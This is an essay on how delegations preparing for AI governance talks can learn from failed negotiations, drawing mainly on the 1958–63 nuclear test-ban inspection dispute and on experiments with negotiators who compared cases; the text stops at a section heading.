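# Learning from Failed International Negotiations Before New AI Governance Talks

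## What counts as a failed negotiation and as learning from it

Diplomats and scholars study failed international negotiations partly so that later ones go better. They have done this for arms control, trade and climate, and officials and advocates often urge the same for the talks governments now hold on artificial intelligence (AI). A delegation preparing for AI talks can look back on some eighty years of attempts to control dangerous technologies by agreement, beginning with the atomic bomb. Many of those attempts failed. What can the delegation learn from them that it could not work out from the agenda alone?

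The agenda is fairly concrete. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel, a line through which governments warn each other of serious AI incidents. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the text would define an "incident" and who would staff each end of the line. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account of China's state broadcaster, also asked in its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* how quickly a government must report, what it must share, and what happens if it stays silent. Diplomats have settled similar questions for nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks, with mixed results.

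The case for a retrospective review, a deliberate study of a past negotiation to improve a later one, is harder to make than it first seems. Earlier talks failed in quite different ways, some probably had no chance of success, and most of the people who learned from them have since left their posts.

### Four ways to fail

The plainest kind of failure is an impasse, in which a negotiation ends without agreement. Negotiations over the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, ended this way.

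A negotiation can also fail after the negotiators have agreed on a text, because most treaties bind a state only once its own institutions have ratified them. President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the United States Senate rejected it in 1999. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states, including the United States, ratify it, and it is still not in force.

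In other cases, the parties ratify an agreement and then do not comply with it. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. In 2020, investigators from the organisation that oversees the convention concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine in 2017.

The last kind of failure is an agreement too weak for its stated purpose, such as the short political accord that closed the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, which contained no binding emissions cuts. People disagree most about this kind because they judge the same text against different purposes. A recent example is the UN conference on autonomous weapons held in Geneva in November 2026. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) defines these as weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention in those functions. The states agreed that a group of experts should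 spend two years developing an instrument and recommending whether it should be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The conference failed by the standard of the UN Secretary-General, who had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026. It looks better when compared with the previous ten years and more of discussion, which had produced no decision to draft anything. A reviewer who calls such an outcome a failure therefore has to state whose purpose they are judging it against.

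The kind of failure also determines where a reviewer should look. After a failed ratification, the most relevant events may have taken place in a legislature, and the diplomats' conduct may matter little. After non-compliance, the reviewer should look at verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that the two have yet to settle which operations count as major. The agreement is currently a voluntary commitment, a public pledge by a state or company that no law enforces. Such a pledge needs no ratification, but it can still fail through weakness or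 non-compliance, and outsiders may not notice non-compliance without verification.

Procedure is often the place to start when explaining a weak agreement or an impasse. The Geneva conference worked by consensus, so any one state could block a decision. A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for the negotiation of an instrument, according to Anews's report of the Red Cross statement. That majority could not adopt a negotiating mandate in Geneva without consensus. The advocates may have persuaded nearly everyone and still failed, so the outcome alone does not show that they argued badly.

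### Whether a deal was there to be found

Whether a failed negotiation reflects a lack of skill depends on the bargaining range, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal.

Imagine that two states, North and South, negotiate over how many times a year foreign inspectors may visit each side's largest data centres. North fears cheating and will accept no fewer than 6 visits. South fears for its secrets and will accept at most 10. Any number from 6 to 10 leaves both better off than no deal, so this is the bargaining range. If the talks still collapse, the fault lies in how they were conducted, and better conduct could have saved them. Perhaps North opened at 40 and South's envoy took it as an insult, or the two sides spent the week on the wording of the preamble.

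If South's limit is 4 instead, and North still needs at least 6, the range is empty and even a patient chair cannot find a number both will accept. Agreement is possible only if what the parties want or what the deal contains changes. An inspection method that exposes fewer secrets, a trade concession from North, or a bad accident that frightens South's leaders might each raise South's limit to 7, which would open a range of 6 to 7. Negotiators can supply the first two themselves if they think of them in time, but they can only wait for the third.

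The two collapses look the same from outside. South has every reason to say "never more than 4" even if its true limit is 10, because revealing that limit would invite the other side to push it there. A reviewer who writes that a gentler opening offer would have produced a deal is making a counterfactual claim, a claim about what would have happened if one condition or decision had been different. The claim can only be true if there was a range of terms both sides would have accepted, and the evidence for that is usually in both governments' files.

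Research on commercial bargaining gives a further reason for caution. In *Negotiation Impasses*, Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2022) reviewed the management literature and criticised it for treating an impasse as a failure whenever the range is positive. If a seller would take $200 and a buyer would pay $230, the range is $30, but one of them may still want to walk away, for instance to look tough to future customers. They sort impasses into wanted ones, which suit both sides, forced ones, which suit one side, and unwanted ones, which suit neither. When they surveyed people about their most recent negotiation that ended without a deal, 17% described a wanted impasse, 39% a forced one and 44% an unwanted one.

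These are people's own accounts of everyday dealings between two parties, so the percentages should not be applied to diplomacy. The underlying point still applies, because a government may refuse terms it could otherwise accept out of concern for its reputation, its voters or other talks. The definition of the range requires counting these concerns too, and once they are counted, a range that seemed to exist may turn out to be empty.

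The same review gives reason to doubt the common belief that a good negotiator gets a deal. Negotiations often end without one. Schweinsberg and colleagues cite an analysis of 25 million eBay negotiations, 55% of which ended in an impasse. Yet the exercises used to train negotiators and run experiments encourage agreement. In the text of more than 175 exercises, Schweinsberg and colleagues found 3,055 uses of words that signal agreement and 232 of words that signal impasse. The range of possible deals is also wide, at 72% to 100% in some popular exercises, compared with about 5% in real car purchases. They also describe an "agreement bias", in which negotiators accept deals that are worse than their alternatives. A delegation that left Geneva or Shenzhen determined never to go home without a deal again might therefore have learned the wrong lesson.

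Some observers think the range of possible AI agreements between Washington and Beijing is narrow. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the September summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. If he is right, studying earlier negotiating technique could improve the details of an incident channel but would do little to produce a larger treaty. Technique matters much more if there is a wider range that neither side has explored. Nobody outside the two governments can be very sure whether there is.

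### Who learns, and what

Saying that "the United States learned" something from a failed negotiation is convenient but vague, because it doesn't specify who learned. An envoy who saw a proposal fail can remember why. A delegation can learn if its members compare notes and agree on what happened. A ministry learns only if someone writes the conclusion down and someone else finds it and acts on it years later. A government has learned only when the conclusion reaches the people who approve the negotiating instructions, who may work elsewhere.

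*Learning in Political Analysis* (2023), a review of research on how political actors learn, uses Heikkila and Gerlak's definition of collective learning as both a process and its products. In the process, people acquire information, assess or translate it, and spread it through the group. The products are new shared ideas, strategies, rules or policies. If the process breaks down at any point, individuals know something but their institution behaves as before.

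Such breaks are routine. American diplomats usually change posts every two or three years, and a new president replaces thousands of appointees. Governments keep negotiating files secret, often for decades, so a successor without the right clearance may know less about a past round than historians eventually will. Responsibility also moves between ministries. Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the American side of the 2026 US–China AI dialogue, and officials are preparing it within the two countries' trade consultations, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The report calls the September meeting the first AI dialogue between the two countries, perhaps meaning the first in a new series, but White House and State Department officials held AI talks with China in Geneva in 2024. A Treasury team would not have the State Department's knowledge of those talks unless someone passed it on.

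Learning varies in depth. Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, distinguished simple from complex learning, and Levy (1994) took up the distinction in a wider survey of the field, *Learning and foreign policy*. In simple learning, an actor uses new information to choose better means to the same ends. In complex learning, the actor recognises that its goals conflict and revises them or their order of priority. Nye found different degrees of learning across five areas of the nuclear relationship. Levy defines learning as a change in beliefs that results from experience or from observing events, and the new belief need not be more accurate than the old one.

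Two Cold War episodes show the difference. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the following year the two governments set up a direct line. Both wanted to avoid an accidental war before and after the crisis, so this was simple learning. Missile defence is harder to classify. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, defended anti-missile systems as plainly a good thing, but in 1972 his government signed a treaty that limited them. If Soviet leaders had come to believe that defending their own cities could make a nuclear war more likely, they had changed one of their goals, and the learning was complex. But they may also have feared that the Americans would build the better system, which would have given them a reason to sign without changing their beliefs about defence.

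Simple learning helps negotiators find a deal within an existing bargaining range, for example by defining an AI incident more clearly. Complex learning can change the limits of what a government will accept, and so create a range where there was none. Complex learning seems a lot to expect from a review that a few officials write after a bad conference.

### When a lesson counts as applied

Leaders often cite lessons from history, but it is harder for them to show that a lesson guided their decisions. Levy notes that Truman invoked the "lessons of Munich" over Korea, Eden over Suez, Kennedy over the Cuban missiles, Johnson over Vietnam and Bush over the Persian Gulf. The lesson they drew from Munich was that concessions to an aggressor invite further aggression. Each leader was using an analogy, which means drawing a conclusion about a present case from a past one thought to be similar.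 The five crises were so different that they are unlikely to have all resembled 1938 equally. The analogy may have shaped each leader's decision or helped him win support for one he had already made.

Lebow and Zhang (2024), in *History, Learning, and International Relations*, write that historical lessons often frame the context of a decision and help determine what counts as a threat. But *Learning, Realism, and Alliances* (1994) proposes that people tend to draw lessons only from high-impact events, such as large wars and depressions, and that these lessons tend to be simple ones about which policies succeed and which fail. If so, almost nobody would learn anything from a technical negotiation that failed quietly, however instructive it was.

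An applied lesson has to meet a stricter standard than a cited one. Three conditions together seem reasonable:

1. The negotiators drew the lesson from the earlier case, and documents, testimony or their own conduct at the time can show it.
2. They changed the design or the conduct of the later talks accordingly, for example the agenda, the decision rule or the terms of verification.
3. A change of interests does not explain the result equally well.

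The third condition matters most. In the earlier example, talks between North and South collapsed when South would accept no more than 4 visits. Five years later they meet again and sign an agreement for 7. South's chief negotiator writes in her memoirs that both sides had learned to settle the method of inspection before the number of visits, and the records confirm that they reversed the order, so the first two conditions hold. But if South's chip industry had meanwhile fallen so far behind that it had few secrets left to protect, South would have accepted 7 visits in any order. Even a sincere lesson would then have made no difference to the agreement, and the third condition would fail.

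Complex learning complicates this a little because it is itself a change in what a government wants. If South raised its limit because a study of the first collapse had convinced it that secrecy was making it less secure, the lesson produced the new interest and the condition holds. The rival explanations are changes that come from elsewhere, such as a new government, a shift in relative power, a cheaper technology or a disaster. Often a lesson and such a change arrive together, one opening the range and the other helping the parties find a deal within it. In those cases, we can say only that the lesson may have contributed. An applied lesson can also be a bad one. Eden acted on his reading of the 1930s at Suez in 1956 and had to withdraw within weeks.

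Three AI settings provide cases for the test. The United States and China have their incident channel and a series of talks that the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as a diplomatic term for advanced AI, without claiming that machines already surpass people. At the UN, states have discussed autonomous weapons under a consensus rule for more than a decade but have not yet begun to negotiate a binding treaty. Since 2023, governments have also held a series of AI summits, around which the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, have made voluntary safety commitments.

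## How a failed negotiation is reviewed

Foreign ministries seem to have no common manual for reviewing a failed negotiation, but they can borrow methods from historians, political scientists and soldiers. A careful review would probably go through seven steps:

1. Decide what counts as failure, and by whose purpose.
2. Rebuild the sequence of offers and decisions, with dates.
3. Work out what each side wanted and what its politics at home would allow, from its own records where possible.
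4. List the rival explanations.
5. Test them, partly with counterfactuals.
6. State the lesson together with the conditions under which it holds.
7. Give someone the job of acting on it.

The nuclear test-ban talks that stalled in early 1963 make a good worked example because the American papers are now open and the dispute was, on the surface, about how many on-site inspections the Soviet Union would allow on its territory each year. It offered three, and the United States asked for seven.

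### What failed, and in what order

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating in Geneva in October 1958 to end all nuclear tests. In August 1963 they signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but allowed them underground. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American documents, call the treaty a public health success, since it ended the fallout from the superpowers' tests, but a failure of the larger attempt to ban testing altogether. Kennedy also wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. The treaty did little for that, since France and China never signed it and went on testing in the atmosphere, and a new nuclear power could still test underground. The rest of this example treats the lack of a comprehensive ban as the failure.

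Seismographs could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. They asked for fewer visits over time, while the Soviet offer went from three to zero, back to two or three, then to zero again.

| When | Washington's position (inspections a year) | Moscow's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 12 to 20 | Usually three, then none from November 1961 |
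| October 1962 | 8 to 10 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | Two or three |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10, with private permission to settle at five | Two or three |
| After the January talks | Seven | Three |
| 15 July 1963 | Prefers inspections, accepts a partial ban without them | None |

Putting the offers in order also reveals a misunderstanding. In late October 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean spoke with Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, and Khrushchev came to believe that Dean had offered to accept two to four inspections. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) replied that the only numbers Dean had mentioned were eight to ten. No American record of the conversation exists, although Burr and Montford note that the interpreter supported Dean. According to Wittner's *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*, Khrushchev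 had by then persuaded the rest of the Soviet leadership to agree to two or three, and he felt betrayed when Kennedy asked for more. The Soviets believed they had already met the American demand, while the Americans thought bargaining had just begun.

The two sides then held ten private meetings in January 1963. They exchanged lists of seismic stations and data on background noise until the Soviet delegate, Nikolai Fedorenko, ended the talks on 31 January (U.S. State Department, *Editorial Note*). A review that considers only the gap between three and seven inspections would leave out most of the agenda. At the meeting of 22 January, the American side named three other open matters: how inspectors would work, the number of seismic stations, and the stations' location and quality (U.S. State Department, *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22*).

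### Interests and limits at home

Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and conservatives in both parties were attacking his inspection terms as too soft. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing, and their open opposition in Senate hearings would probably have defeated a treaty. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, thought that having no ban was riskier for the United States than having an imperfectly verified one, but much of his own department disagreed.

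The Soviet side is harder to document. In his memoirs, Khrushchev wrote that foreign inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. He also had recent reason to worry about spies, since the KGB had just caught Oleg Penkovsky, a military intelligence officer who was passing secrets to the West. His suspicion had some basis, as Burr and Montford point out that Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the country. Khrushchev also had his colleagues to consider. In December 1962 a Soviet contact named Zhukov told Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who carried messages between the two leaders, that Khrushchev needed results to show for his policy towards the West. Zhukov added that the leadership felt "hoodwinked" over the three inspections, according to a later account by Dean Rusk, the secretary of state (U.S. State Department,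 *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor* of the Saturday Review).

Almost everything in the last paragraph comes from American files or a retired leader's memoirs. Critical oral history, which James Blight, Janet Lang and David Welch developed in the 1980s, is one attempt to fill this kind of gap. Organisers bring former decision-makers from opposing sides together for several days with historians and declassified documents. Participants come without prepared papers, and the scholars and documents help check memories that UNH Magazine's *Wage Peace, Not War* says may be "faulty, incomplete or self-serving". The first conference, in 1987, brought together McNamara and others from Kennedy's circle to discuss the Cuban missile crisis. The History and Public Policy Program's *Critical Oral History Conference Series*, now at the University of Maryland, still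 uses the format.

The method has weaknesses for a ministry preparing for its next negotiation. That first conference took place 25 years after the crisis. The organisers also depend on who agrees to come, and Lang told UNH Magazine that without McNamara as "bait" they would probably not have got Fidel Castro. *What's so Critical About Critical Oral History?* (2024) argues that the method's founders took little from the methods or theory of oral history, and that the result is hard to tell apart from ordinary expert interviews. This may matter less to a diplomat than to a historian, since most reviews don't include even an ordinary interview with the other side's negotiator.

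### Testing the explanations

Political scientists test explanations of a single case by process tracing. They work out what they should find at each stage of the case if a given explanation were true, then look for it. An explanation becomes much weaker if something it requires did not happen, and much stronger if they find evidence that only it can account for, though most evidence is less decisive than this.

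The failure to agree on inspections has at least three possible explanations. The two sides' numbers may have been close enough to split the difference, and bad bargaining may have prevented a deal. The gap may instead have made a real difference to the chance of catching a cheat. Or Moscow may have feared spies and would have resisted more than a token number of inspections.

If a compromise had been possible, we would expect Moscow to have shown some interest in four or five. Kennedy had authorised William Foster, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), to settle at five, but Burr and Montford report that the Soviets were interested only in two or three. In March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one". Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, also saw no evidence that Moscow would accept five or six (Wiesner, *Memorandum From the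 President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*).

Two counterfactuals help here, each changing one thing that could easily have gone differently. If Dean had given Kuznetsov the figure of "8 to 10" inspections in writing, Khrushchev would have had no reason to think that two or three would be enough, and he might never have asked his colleagues for them. That would have spared the two governments some bad feeling, but it is hard to see how it would have produced a treaty. If Kennedy had accepted three, the other matters would still have been open, and he would have had to take a weaker text to a Senate that already disliked the stronger one. The likely result would have been a failed ratification instead of an impasse.

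In February 1963 Foster expected 40 or 50 tremors a year in the Soviet Union that instruments could not identify, according to a *Memorandum for the File* by CIA director John McCone, which the State Department has since published. A simple calculation illustrates the detection explanation, though it does not reconstruct either government's analysis. Suppose inspectors choose at random among 50 ambiguous events and always recognise a test when they reach the right place. If one of the 50 is a hidden test, three inspections find it with probability 3/50, or 6%, and seven with probability 7/50, or 14%. If five are hidden tests, three inspections miss them all with probability 45/50 × 44/49 × 43/48, or about 72%, so they find at least one with probability 28%. Seven inspections raise this to 55%.

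| Chance of finding at least one hidden test | 3 inspections | 5 inspections | 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden test among 50 events | 6% | 10% | 14% |
| 5 hidden tests among 50 events | 28% | 42% | 55% |
| 1 hidden test among 25 events | 12% | 20% | 28% |
| 5 hidden tests among 25 events | 50% | 71% | 84% |

The difference between three and seven inspections mattered against a state that planned a series of tests, but neither number was much use against a single test. The lower half of the table shows the effect of intelligence, which the dispute over quotas obscured. Foster thought that intelligence might rule out as many as half of the ambiguous events. If it did so without discarding any real tests, three inspections would do nearly as well as seven did without that screening.

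The true odds could be higher or lower. They could be higher because inspectors would not choose at random. Kennedy observed in his letter that a tremor in a region without earthquakes would be highly suspicious. They could be lower because a small test might never appear among the 50, and no quota would help inspectors find it. According to Foster, the smallest explosion the system would reliably detect was one kiloton in granite and ten to twenty kilotons in tuff, a soft volcanic rock.

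A government also cannot work out from the arithmetic whether 28% is enough. Mark Daley, a Canadian computer scientist, calls each of the two numbers a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept (Daley, *Proving the Negative*, 2026). Fedorenko had made a similar point to Foster, arguing that if Washington could halve its quota, the earlier figure had had no foundation (U.S. State Department, *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16*). This is slightly unfair, because the Americans had arrived at 20 by planning to sample a fifth of the unidentified events. A fifth of 40 or 50 is eight to ten, which was their figure at the end of 1962, so their quota seems to have been based on the seismology for a while. But no seismologist could say why a fifth was the right share, and a quota of seven was already less than a fifth.

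What happened next is consistent with a fear of espionage but does not prove it. If Moscow objected to the inspectors themselves, better seismology would not have changed its position, and it would have welcomed a treaty that needed no inspectors. On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections and agreed to the partial ban, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks. When the Western negotiators offered safeguards against spying, he compared them to a cat promising not to eat the bacon. But a leader who had lost interest in a comprehensive ban would have behaved the same way. Averell Harriman, the American negotiator, thought Khrushchev wanted a quick treaty to isolate China. Whatever he feared, Khrushchev had also been willing to admit a few inspectors the previous December.

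Fear of inspectors and a limit set by his colleagues seem to explain best why Khrushchev would not go above three inspections. The detection problem, reinforced by pressure from the Senate, explains why Kennedy would not come down to three. If that is right, no number was acceptable to both leaders on the terms then under discussion. Burr and Montford also doubt that a compromise on the number would have been enough. I would be less confident in this conclusion if the Soviet leadership's minutes showed it debating a fourth or fifth inspection.

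### From an explanation to a lesson

Each explanation implies different advice for the next delegation. If the talks failed because negotiators didn't split a small difference, they should put figures in writing and propose their fallback sooner. This is easy to do and probably good advice in any case. If the problem was detection, they should spend money on instruments and reduce the number of ambiguous events before arguing about quotas. If it was espionage, they need to change what inspectors are allowed to see.

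Wiesner's proposal dealt with more than one of these at once. About three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. He suggested a five-year quota of 15 inspections for the whole country, which averaged Khrushchev's three a year, and a separate five-year quota of 10 for the Kuriles alone. The Americans could use no more than four of the first and three of the second in any year. Khrushchev could tell his colleagues that the national figure was still three, and Kennedy could tell the Senate that up to seven inspections were possible in one year.

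In the partial treaty, negotiators applied the espionage lesson more bluntly by excluding underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors. Underground testing then became routine, and the arms race continued through it. Some of the explosions also leaked radioactive gas and particles across borders (National Security Archive, 2013). A reviewer who recommends accepting only the part of a deal that needs no inspection should state what that part leaves out.

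The lesson also needs to be stated with its conditions. Wiesner's idea could only work if both governments wanted a ban and if most of the suspicious events happened far from the secrets. To judge whether it would carry over to inspections of AI data centres, officials can use a procedure from *Thinking in Time* (1986), by the Harvard scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May. They first separate what they know about the present situation from what is unclear and what they presume. They then list the similarities and differences between the past case and the present one.

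For the test ban and AI, the lists might begin like this:

- **Likenesses:** Instruments leave some doubt about whether the other side is cheating. Inspectors who could remove the doubt might also learn secrets.
- **Differences:** Earthquakes cluster in places where there is little to hide, but a single computing cluster may run commercial, intelligence and military work side by side. Daley adds that some nuclear agreements rested on an acceptance of parity, whereas a government that expects a lasting lead in AI may not want monitoring at all.

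The first difference alone rules out simply copying the Kurile quota. A delegation would need a technical way to separate evidence of compliance from everything else on the machines, and Daley concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state.

Officials under pressure skip writing down the differences between a past case and the present one. Neustadt and May's example was the American response to swine flu in 1976. Shortform's *Thinking in Time Summary* describes how officials fixed on the pandemic of 1918 and neglected how 1976 was different. The government began vaccinating the whole country against a pandemic that never arrived. Yuen Foong Khong later found similar habits in American decisions on Vietnam.

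The last step is to make someone responsible for the lesson. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, the former American diplomat James Goodby describes the creation of ACDA in 1961 as an attempt to concentrate expertise on arms control indefinitely, rather than appoint a "czar" for one problem. As a technical example, Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system of the 1996 test-ban treaty. This meant that work on detection was still under way when the politics changed. But he warns that AI negotiators cannot wait two decades.

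### Reviews that officials actually made

Armies hold an after-action review soon after an operation ends. The people who took part ask what they meant to happen, what happened, why the two differed, and what they should do next time. The review is quick and draws on fresh memories, but it doesn't include the enemy's account.

American officials did something close to this in 1963. The day after Fedorenko ended the January meetings, an ACDA official sent the State Department a short assessment for possible use in briefing Rusk before he saw Kennedy. The official thought that Moscow still wanted a test ban and was shifting the talks to a larger conference in Geneva as a tactic, so that other countries would press Washington for easier terms. Rusk met Kennedy that day, but the State Department's historians found no record of what they said, so we don't know whether the assessment influenced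 either man. The official was right that Moscow wanted some kind of test ban, but gave no hint that Khrushchev would abandon inspections altogether within six months.

Wiesner's memorandum went further by listing rival explanations. Khrushchev might not want a ban at the moment, he might be driving a hard bargain, or domestic politics might keep him from accepting more than three inspections. Wiesner addressed the memorandum to Kennedy and sent a longer version to Harriman on 19 June, less than a month before Harriman met Khrushchev. At the end of June, the Americans and British agreed on a plan for Moscow. They would avoid numbers at first, stress the principle of inspection and offer safeguards against espionage. If that failed, they would seek the partial ban.

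The negotiators appear to have applied a lesson from the earlier round, since they knew what had wrecked it and changed the order of discussion in response. The change did not save the comprehensive ban, because Khrushchev had withdrawn the principle as well as the number. The partial treaty did follow, but the new order doesn't explain much of that either. Khrushchev had already called for a three-environment ban in a speech on 2 July, and the missile crisis and his quarrel with China had given him his own reasons to want one.

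ACDA also later wrote an official history, one of the administrative histories that President Johnson asked government agencies to prepare near the end of his term. Its chapter on the talks was classified secret (ACDA, *Comprehensive Test Ban*). The chapter opens by attributing the failure of 1963 to a disagreement over verification. The United States believed that seismic signals alone could not identify a significant number of underground events, while the Soviet Union claimed that each country's own instruments were sufficient. This is the American version of the detection explanation. Later American negotiators were the most likely readers, but it is unclear whether any of them used the history.

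### What distorts a review

Hindsight is the most familiar problem. Khrushchev rejected the partial ban outright from August 1962, when Washington and London offered it, until late the following spring. Yet because the ban succeeded in July 1963, it now seems obvious that the negotiators should have pursued it that January. A delegation can protect itself a little by writing down before the talks what it expects the other side to accept, and why. The reviewer can then compare the outcome with what people believed at the time.

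A reviewer who has only one side's archives tends to attribute that side's conduct to its reasoning and the other side's to its character. American documents from 1963 are full of internal arguments about seismology, the Senate and the Joint Chiefs. Officials in Moscow presumably argued among themselves too, but the American documents mostly describe the Soviet Union as "adamant".

Participants also protect themselves. Dean had reason to deny that he had offered two to four inspections, and Khrushchev had reason to insist that he had, because he had staked his standing on that number. Wiesner was in an awkward position too, since Zhukov claimed that Wiesner had once told him two or three inspections would be enough. When Wiesner later listed possible reasons for the impasse, he did not include a misunderstanding, perhaps because he thought it no longer mattered. Still, it would be better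 for someone who was not involved in any of the possible explanations to list them.

Secrecy can hide an error for years. After a series of American underground tests in 1958, Air Force analysts concluded that small Soviet earthquakes were far more common than the experts at Geneva had assumed, and that inspectors would therefore face many more ambiguous events. Washington presented this to the conference in January 1959. Soviet delegates rightly objected to the numbers, which were too high by a significant factor. Burr and Montford explain that the analysts' work was so highly classified that several years passed before anyone found the mistake. A review written in 1960 would have repeated it, even if the reviewers were honest and had good access.

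A sound review can still mislead if the case is unusual. Critical oral history began with the Cuban missile crisis, and officials who want a lesson about arms control tend to turn to the same few dramatic episodes. Well-known cases have better documents and more living witnesses, but they are also atypical, often because a president took charge in person, as Kennedy did in 1963. A routine technical negotiation that broke down between deputy ministers may be much closer to what an AI delegation will face. Reviewers could at least compare one such case with the famous one, since laboratory experiments suggest that negotiators learn more from comparing two cases than from studying either alone.

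## Experiments on negotiators who study or experience failure

The advice to compare cases comes from experiments in business schools. Experimenters have some advantages over historians because they know the worst deal each side would accept, decide who studies what, and can watch dozens of pairs attempt the same deal. They have also studied people who had just failed to reach agreement or had done badly in an earlier negotiation. Reading about other people's negotiations helped when the readers had the right instructions, but personally going through a bad negotiation often did harm.

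### Comparing two cases

Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner (2003), in *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams*, tested whether people who read about a contingent contract, in which the terms depend on how an uncertain event turns out, would use one soon afterwards in their own negotiation. In their example, a city and a company building a power plant could not agree on a price for electricity because they had different forecasts for the price of oil, the plant's fuel. They settled by tying the electricity price to the future oil price.

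An invented example shows why this works. Suppose the city will pay at most $52 a unit on average and the company needs at least $58, so no fixed price suits both. The city thinks there is an 80% chance that oil will stay cheap, and the company thinks there is an 80% chance it will become expensive. They agree on $48 if oil is cheap and $62 if it is expensive. The city expects to pay 0.8 × 48 + 0.2 × 62 = $50.80, and the company expects to receive 0.2 × 48 + 0.8 × 62 = $59.20. Each side expects a price within its limit, so both can sign, even though at least one forecast must be wrong.

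The participants were 270 MBA students and middle-level sales managers on real training courses. Working in pairs, they spent about 20 minutes on two cases of roughly 225 words each. In one case a merchant and a buyer argued over a shipment, and in the other two brothers argued over an inherited farm. Both cases ended with a contingent contract. Some pairs described and judged each solution in turn, while others said what the two negotiations had in common. Everyone then had up to an hour to negotiate a deal face to face. The deal looked nothing like either case, but a contingent contract would make it more valuable. Another 1,110 students and managers, who received no training, served as a baseline.

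Of the groups that had compared the cases, 40% (24 of 60) wrote a contingent contract, compared with 22% (8 of 37) of those that had analysed the cases separately and 23% (50 of 213) of those with no training. Reading two good cases one after the other therefore showed no benefit on this measure.

The pairs' written answers help to explain the difference. All the pairs told to compare the cases drew links between them, compared with 18% of the others. In the answers that the researchers coded for content, 55% of the comparing pairs grasped the principle behind the contract, compared with 32% of the rest. Pairs that considered the cases separately tended to retell the details or make remarks such as "family issues are tricky".

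People seem to store a case under its surface details and remember it when those details recur. Loewenstein and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which students learned a rule of probability from a problem set in one context, such as the weather. They applied the rule correctly 73% of the time to a new problem in the same context, but only 43% of the time in a different one, such as golf. An official who has read about seismic inspections may well think of them when someone mentions uranium, but not when the subject is a software audit that raises the same difficulty.

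Negotiators who had compared cases also reached more valuable deals, with an average expected joint value of $4.76 million, against $4.28 million after separate analysis and $4.19 million with no training. Deals with a contingent contract were worth about $1.2 million more than deals without one, so an 18-percentage-point difference in how often people wrote them would add about $0.22 million to the average. That is a little under half of the gap between the two trained groups. The rest may reflect chance or some other benefit of the training.

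The difference between 40% and 22% was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), with a rough 95% confidence interval from about zero to 37 percentage points. The test across all three groups was significant, partly because the untrained sample was large. The overall percentages also combine pairs who stayed together to face another pair with pairs who split up. The last row of the table adds people from earlier experiments who had studied the cases alone.

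| Share of negotiations that produced a contingent contract | No training | Cases analysed separately | Cases compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained as a pair, negotiated as a pair | 25% (42 of 171) | 26% (5 of 19) | 37% (7 of 19) |
| Trained as a pair, negotiated alone | 19% (8 of 42) | 17% (3 of 18) | 41% (17 of 41) |
| Trained alone, negotiated alone | – | 24% (20 of 83) | 58% (47 of 81) |

The pairs that stayed together most resemble a delegation, but their advantage of 7 in 19 over 5 in 19 could easily be luck. The last row is better evidence for comparing cases, because the gap there is far too large to put down to chance. That row pools experiments that the same researchers published in 1999 and 2000 with another that was then under review. The first of these papers, *Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation* (Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner, 1999), reported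 that business students were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy after comparing the cases. It also reported that undergraduates proposed fewer simple compromises after the training. *Learning and Transfer* (Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson, 2003) added three experiments with novices and found that the more help people had comparing the cases, the more often they used the strategy in a live negotiation.

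The same three researchers worked on all of these experiments, and no independent team seems to have directly replicated any of them. Other psychologists have reported similar benefits from comparing examples in mathematics and physics, which makes the general effect easier to believe, though its size in negotiation is less certain.

Few of the students compared cases with different surface details unless instructed to, even when they were told that the cases would help in the negotiation ahead. If diplomats are like these students, sending a delegation a file on the Baruch Plan with a note saying that it is relevant would probably help little. Adding a file on a second negotiation and asking what the two have in common might help more.

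### After an impasse or an unfair result

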